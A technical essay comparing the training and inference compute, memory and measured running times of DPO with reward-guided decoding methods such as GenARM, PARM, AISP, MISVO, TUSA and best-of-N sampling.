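Suppose a developer trains three times on 60,000 preference pairs with 400 tokens in each response, for a total of 144 million training tokens. A training step takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, of which 2 compute the model's output and 4 work out how the weights should change. DPO also needs the original model's probability for every response, which takes another 2.

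Training a 70B model with DPO then takes 144 million × 8 × 70 billion operations, or about 8.1 × 10¹⁹. Training a 7B autoregressive reward model takes 144 million × 6 × 7 billion, or about 0.6 × 10¹⁹, which is 7.5 × 10¹⁹ fewer. Guidance adds 14 billion operations for every output token, so it cancels out that difference after about 5.3 billion tokens.

Best-of-16 with a 7B reward model overtakes DPO in total compute much sooner, after about 32 million output tokens, because every token needs 15 extra passes through the 70B model and 16 through the reward model. AISP with 32 rounds of 32 responses does so after about 470,000 tokens, which is fewer than 1,000 answers of 500 tokens. For a service that writes 10,000 such answers a day, best-of-16 uses more compute than DPO within a week, while guidance by the 7B model takes nearly three years to reach that point.

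The size of the guide matters most. For D training tokens, guidance by an autoregressive reward model breaks even with DPO after

D × (4P/G − 3)

output tokens. The table varies G and leaves everything else as before.

| Guide for a 70B base model | Break-even point |
|---|---|
| 1B | 40 billion output tokens |
| 7B | 5.3 billion output tokens |
| 70B | 144 million output tokens |

When the guide is as large as the base model, as in GenARM's main experiment with two 7B models, the break-even point is the number of training tokens. Training the guide saves only DPO's extra pass through the original model for each training token, and guidance adds a pass of the same size for each output token. A developer can shrink this saving by computing the original model's probabilities once and storing them for all three epochs, which lowers the break-even point to 48 million tokens. Guidance therefore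 saves much arithmetic only in the weak-to-strong setting, where the guide is much smaller than the model it steers.

With several objectives, the natural comparison is rewarded soups, which merges one fine-tuned copy per objective into a single model before generating. Generation then needs no additional model, as *PARM* notes. If every objective has its own 144 million training tokens, three objectives triple the compute saved by not training the 70B model. GenARM's extra compute per output token also triples, so its break-even point stays at 5.3 billion tokens. PARM runs one guide however many objectives there are, so its break-even point rises to 16 billion.

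These figures somewhat favor guidance. The guide also has to read the prompt, and if prompts are four times as long as answers, the break-even point for the 7B guide falls from 5.3 billion output tokens to about 1.1 billion. Hardware also performs fewer useful operations per second when generating text than when training. The methods differ in quality too, since the 7B guide in the Tulu 2 experiment achieved only part of DPO's improvement at 70B.

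### Memory

Developers often don't have enough GPU memory to train the large model at all. At two bytes per parameter, a 70B model takes 140 GB and a 7B model takes 14 GB. Training every weight with a standard optimiser takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because it also requires storing a gradient, a more precise copy and two running averages for each weight. The 70B model therefore needs 1,120 GB, plus 140 GB for the original model that DPO compares it with, while the 7B guide needs 112 GB. Without counting intermediate results, that requires sixteen 80 GB GPUs for the 70B model and two for the guide.

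Low-rank adapters narrow this memory gap considerably. The optimiser stores extra numbers only for the small adapter, and switching the adapter off recovers the original model for DPO's comparison. Training the 70B model then takes little more than the 140 GB needed to hold the model itself, which guided generation also requires.

Tokenwise guidance requires memory during generation for both models and for each model's stored results on the text so far. GenARM needs one guide per objective, but the guides in the PARM experiments were adapters on the same frozen model. In the three-objective test, GenARM's three adapters together were less than 0.5% of the size of that model. PARM saves substantial memory over GenARM only if the software merges each GenARM adapter into its own copy of the weights. Even with shared weights, GenARM has to run the model three times for each token and store three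 sets of intermediate results.

### Measured times

The published timings come from different GPUs, models and response lengths, so they are comparable only within each experiment.

| Experiment | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens, 7B base and 7B guide, RTX A6000 | GenARM | 7.3 s |
| | ARGS | 7.7 s |
| | CARDS | 87.1 s |
| | Transfer-Q | 130.5 s |
| 512 tokens, 7B base and 1.1B guides, three objectives, A40 | PARM | 39.0 s |
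| | GenARM | 48.4 s |
| | MOD | 59.0 s |
| 32 responses of 128 tokens, 8B base and 13B guide, A100 | Best-of-32 | 7.68 s |
| | One round of AISP | 7.75 s |

In the first experiment, by Xu and colleagues, the running times differ far less than the numbers of operations. With two 7B models, Transfer-Q needs about 200 times as many operations as GenARM but took only 18 times as long. ARGS with ten candidates needs 5.5 times as many as GenARM and took 6% longer. The gap in time is smaller because a GPU generating a single response spends most of its time fetching the model's weights from memory. Once it has fetched them, it can apply them to ten candidates almost as quickly as to one. Transfer-Q can likewise generate its ten completions in parallel, so the user waits for 20 tokens at each step instead of 200.

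This advantage shrinks on a busy server, which already processes many users' requests together and so has little idle capacity for extra candidates. The amount of arithmetic then determines how many users the server can serve. ARGS would look much worse than GenARM under these conditions, although the two are nearly equal in the table.

In the PARM experiment, using one guide instead of three made inference 24% faster. *PARM* describes its inference as k times faster than GenARM's for k objectives, which would mean three times here. Only the guides' work falls to a third, while the base model takes as long as before. Counting parameters gives a ratio of (7 + 3 × 1.1) / (7 + 1.1) = 1.27, close to the measured 1.24. The two measured times imply that each guide added about 9 milliseconds per token and the base model took about 67. At these speeds, PARM would need about 18 objectives to be three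 times as fast as GenARM.

Implementation also affects running time. The version of MOD in this experiment took 22% longer than GenARM, even though both run the same number of models of the same sizes.

### Waiting for AISP and MISVO

Kanai and colleagues found that a round of AISP has only 1% overhead compared with best-of-N, because it updates the noise with a simple weighted average. However, each round needs the rewards from the previous one, so extra GPUs could not run the rounds in parallel. At 7.75 seconds a round, 32 rounds take just over four minutes for a 128-token answer. Best-of-1024 takes equally long on one GPU that can handle only 32 responses at a time, but 32 such GPUs could finish it in under eight seconds.

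Batched AISP uses the hardware more efficiently by processing several prompts at once, with fewer responses for each. With four prompts and eight responses per prompt in each of four rounds, it took 9.35 seconds per prompt, 37% longer than best-of-32. Most of the difference came from short prompts waiting for the longest one in their batch. When Kanai and colleagues sorted the prompts by length first, the overhead fell to 8%.

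This increases the number of prompts processed per hour but doesn't shorten the wait for any one of them, since all four answers arrive together at the end. The timing test also used a smaller search than the test of answer quality, which gave each prompt 128 responses in total. In the quality test, Batched AISP earned higher rewards than best-of-128 as long as each round had at least four responses per prompt.

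Entesari and colleagues found much larger overheads for AISP. They timed the generation of 256 responses of up to 512 tokens on an H200 GPU. AISP and their own method, MISVO, each generated the responses in 16 rounds of 16.

| Method | Time, 1.2B base | Peak memory, 1.2B base | Time, 4B base | Peak memory, 4B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-256 | 24.4 s | 3.7 GB | 79.1 s | 12.2 GB |
| AISP | 43.3 s | 3.5 GB | 195.7 s | 10.5 GB |
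| MISVO | 49.3 s | 10.7 GB | 167.1 s | 38.8 GB |

AISP took 1.8 times as long as best-of-N with the smaller model and 2.5 times as long with the larger one. Given the 1% figure, the weighted averages cannot explain this difference. A likelier cause is that best-of-N generated all 256 responses together, while the other two methods generated 16 at a time and left much of the GPU idle. Kanai and colleagues compared rounds of equal size, so their measurement did not include this effect.

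The reward comparisons use equal numbers of responses, which favors AISP and MISVO because they take longer than best-of-N. In the time they took to generate 256 responses, best-of-N could have generated roughly 450 to 630. Neither paper tests whether AISP and MISVO would still achieve higher rewards if best-of-N had the same amount of time.

MISVO uses memory for a different reason: its penalty requires the hidden states from the first round, and its updates involve values for every token in the vocabulary at every position. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, one set of probabilities for 16 responses of 512 tokens contains about a billion numbers, or 2 GB at two bytes each, and the calculation needs several such arrays. Entesari and colleagues suggest processing them in pieces, which should reduce peak memory use, but they did not test this.

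### Steering only some tokens

Many tokens hardly need guidance. After "in accordance", for example, the next word is almost certainly "with", regardless of the reward model. Hu and colleagues therefore use their value model only where the entropy of the base model's next-token probabilities exceeds a threshold. At those points, the value model scores the ten most likely tokens, and the sampler reweights them.

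The experiments tested Qwen3 and Llama 3 models on harmful requests, general instructions and questions about common misconceptions. Performance usually peaked when between 20% and 80% of tokens were steered, and steering more tokens sometimes made the answers worse. Steering the same number of randomly chosen tokens worked less well. Steering only the first tokens was competitive on harmful requests, where the opening often decides whether the model refuses, but not on general instructions. An entropy threshold of about 1.0 worked well across models and tasks. The base model was more uncertain on harmful requests, so the same threshold led to more steering there.

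The saving is smaller than the share of skipped tokens suggests, because the guide still has to read the tokens it does not steer before it can judge a later one. If it scores c candidates at a fraction ρ of positions, the cost per output token is about

2P + 2G × (1 − ρ + ρc)

If the value model is as large as the base model and c is 10, steering every token takes 11 times as much compute as unguided generation, and steering 20% of tokens takes 3.8 times as much. Best-of-8 with the same value model takes 16 times as much. This agrees with Hu and colleagues' estimate that steering about 20% of tokens matches best-of-8 with roughly a quarter of the compute.

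GenARM's guide scores every candidate in one pass, so c is effectively 1 and the amount of arithmetic is 2P + 2G whatever the value of ρ. Skipping tokens therefore saves no arithmetic under the formula, but it could still shorten the wait, since the guide can process a stretch of finished text in one pass instead of running after every token.

The quality of the value model limits how far these results can be trusted. Its training requires only that its scores over all prefixes of a response average to the response's reward, so it doesn't determine the score of each prefix. Rashid and colleagues identified a similar gap in ordinary reward models. To check the scores, Hu and colleagues inserted a nonsense phrase at different points in responses. The value model gave the inserted text clearly lower scores even late in a response, whereas a model trained to predict the final reward from every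 prefix did so strongly only at the start. However, the main judge of the steered answers was a reward model from the same Skywork family as the one that supplied the training rewards, but a smaller check with GPT-4o showed the same trends.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, base the decision to steer on the guide's uncertainty instead of the base model's. Their guide is a network with only 4 million parameters, which reads the base model's hidden state and accepts or rejects each proposed token. On most tokens it is close to undecided, so their method, TUSA, gives every token a score

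(log 2 − entropy of the guide's decision) × rarity of the token

and consults the guide only if the score exceeds a multiple of its recent average. An undecided guide scores 0 on the first factor, and one that is 90% sure scores 0.37. The second factor, which lies between 0 and 1, mainly excludes words such as "the" and "of". It also gives a low score to "not", which can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Zhu and colleagues reply that a confident guide can make up for a low rarity, but this works only if the rarity is not too close to zero.

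TUSA skipped about half of the steering steps, and its answers had a higher overall preference score than those of constant steering in 14 of 15 comparisons on safety benchmarks. That score combines helpfulness and harmlessness. With the three Mistral models, skipping steps mostly made answers more helpful but less harmless, and harmlessness was lower in eight of nine comparisons. With the two Llama models, harmlessness usually improved too.

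In a profile of Llama 3.1 8B on an H100 GPU, TUSA reduced the number of guide evaluations by 70% but saved almost no time, because the base model accounted for 94% of the time per token. Even a guide that took no time would shorten each step by only about 6%. Sparse steering therefore saves little time when the guide is tiny, and is most useful when a large value model has to score candidates one by one.

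### Guides with a different vocabulary

GenARM adds little compute only if the guide and the base model split text into the same tokens. If they don't, the software has to convert each candidate back into text and run the guide on it using the guide's own tokens. The guide's compute then rises from 2G to about 2cG, as in ARGS. For a 70B base model, a 7B guide and ten candidates, total compute rises from 1.1 to 2.0 times that of unguided generation.

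The conversion also makes the scores less reliable, because a candidate token may end in the middle of a word, and the guide may split the unfinished word differently from the finished one. Scoring only at the ends of words or sentences avoids this but reduces control somewhat. Best-of-N and AISP are unaffected, since they convert each response once, when it is complete.

### Training the model to imitate the sampler

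A developer who has found a good sampling procedure can also train the base model to reproduce its results. Best-of-N distillation does this for best-of-N. If no two responses tie and each one is individually rare, best-of-N returns y with a probability of about

N × p(y | x) × F(y)ᴺ⁻¹

where F(y) is again the chance that a single draw from the base model scores no higher than y. This is a tilted distribution in which the reward is log F(y) and β is 1/(N − 1), so the training methods that aim at a tilted distribution can aim at this one too. The developer estimates F(y) by drawing responses from the base model and counting how many score no higher.

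Those draws take most of the computation. Suppose the developer uses the 70B base model and 7B reward model from before, draws 32 responses of 400 tokens for each of 60,000 prompts, and trains on one response per prompt. Sampling and scoring take about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, nine times as many as the training itself. The whole procedure uses less computation than running best-of-16 for every user after about 57 million output tokens, or 114,000 answers of 500 tokens. Each answer from the trained model takes no more computation than an unguided one. However, the developer can no longer change N or the reward without training again, and the trained model may only approximate best-of-N.

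InfAlign is a framework for the opposite case, in which the developer plans to keep using a procedure such as best-of-N and trains the model to do well under it. It transforms the reward, then applies ordinary reinforcement learning. In an invented example, model A always earns a reward of 1, while model B earns 3 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0, for an average of 0.6. Ordinary training would favor A, but with best-of-8, B earns 3 about 83% of the time and averages 2.5, so a developer who will always run best-of-8 should train towards B. But B is the worse model if the service later generates only one response per request to save money, so this kind of training commits the developer to paying for at least some extra sampling.

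### Access and serving

The choice of method also depends on access to the base model. TUSA needs the base model's logits, so Zhu and colleagues exclude closed models behind commercial interfaces. GenARM and PARM can't be used with those models for the same reason, and AISP and MISVO need even deeper access. A customer of a closed service may therefore have to use best-of-N or QAlign, which multiply the number of generated tokens. The company that runs the model could instead add a small guide, which takes a fraction of the computation.

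Running a guide on a large service also raises problems that do not appear in a test with one prompt. Both models must produce scores before the next token can be chosen, so a delay in either one holds up the response. When users have different preference vectors, PARM needs a different set of adapter weights for each vector, which makes their requests harder to process together. GenARM can use the same guides for all of them and change only the exponents, and this may offset part of PARM's speed advantage.

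Best-of-N fits easily into existing software because each response is an ordinary request, and Lambert observes that related techniques are often used in the "Pro" tiers of chat services. Methods that change hidden states fit less easily. Entesari and colleagues timed one prompt at a time and left the use of MISVO in high-throughput systems to future work, so their figures do not show how MISVO or AISP would perform on a server with many users.
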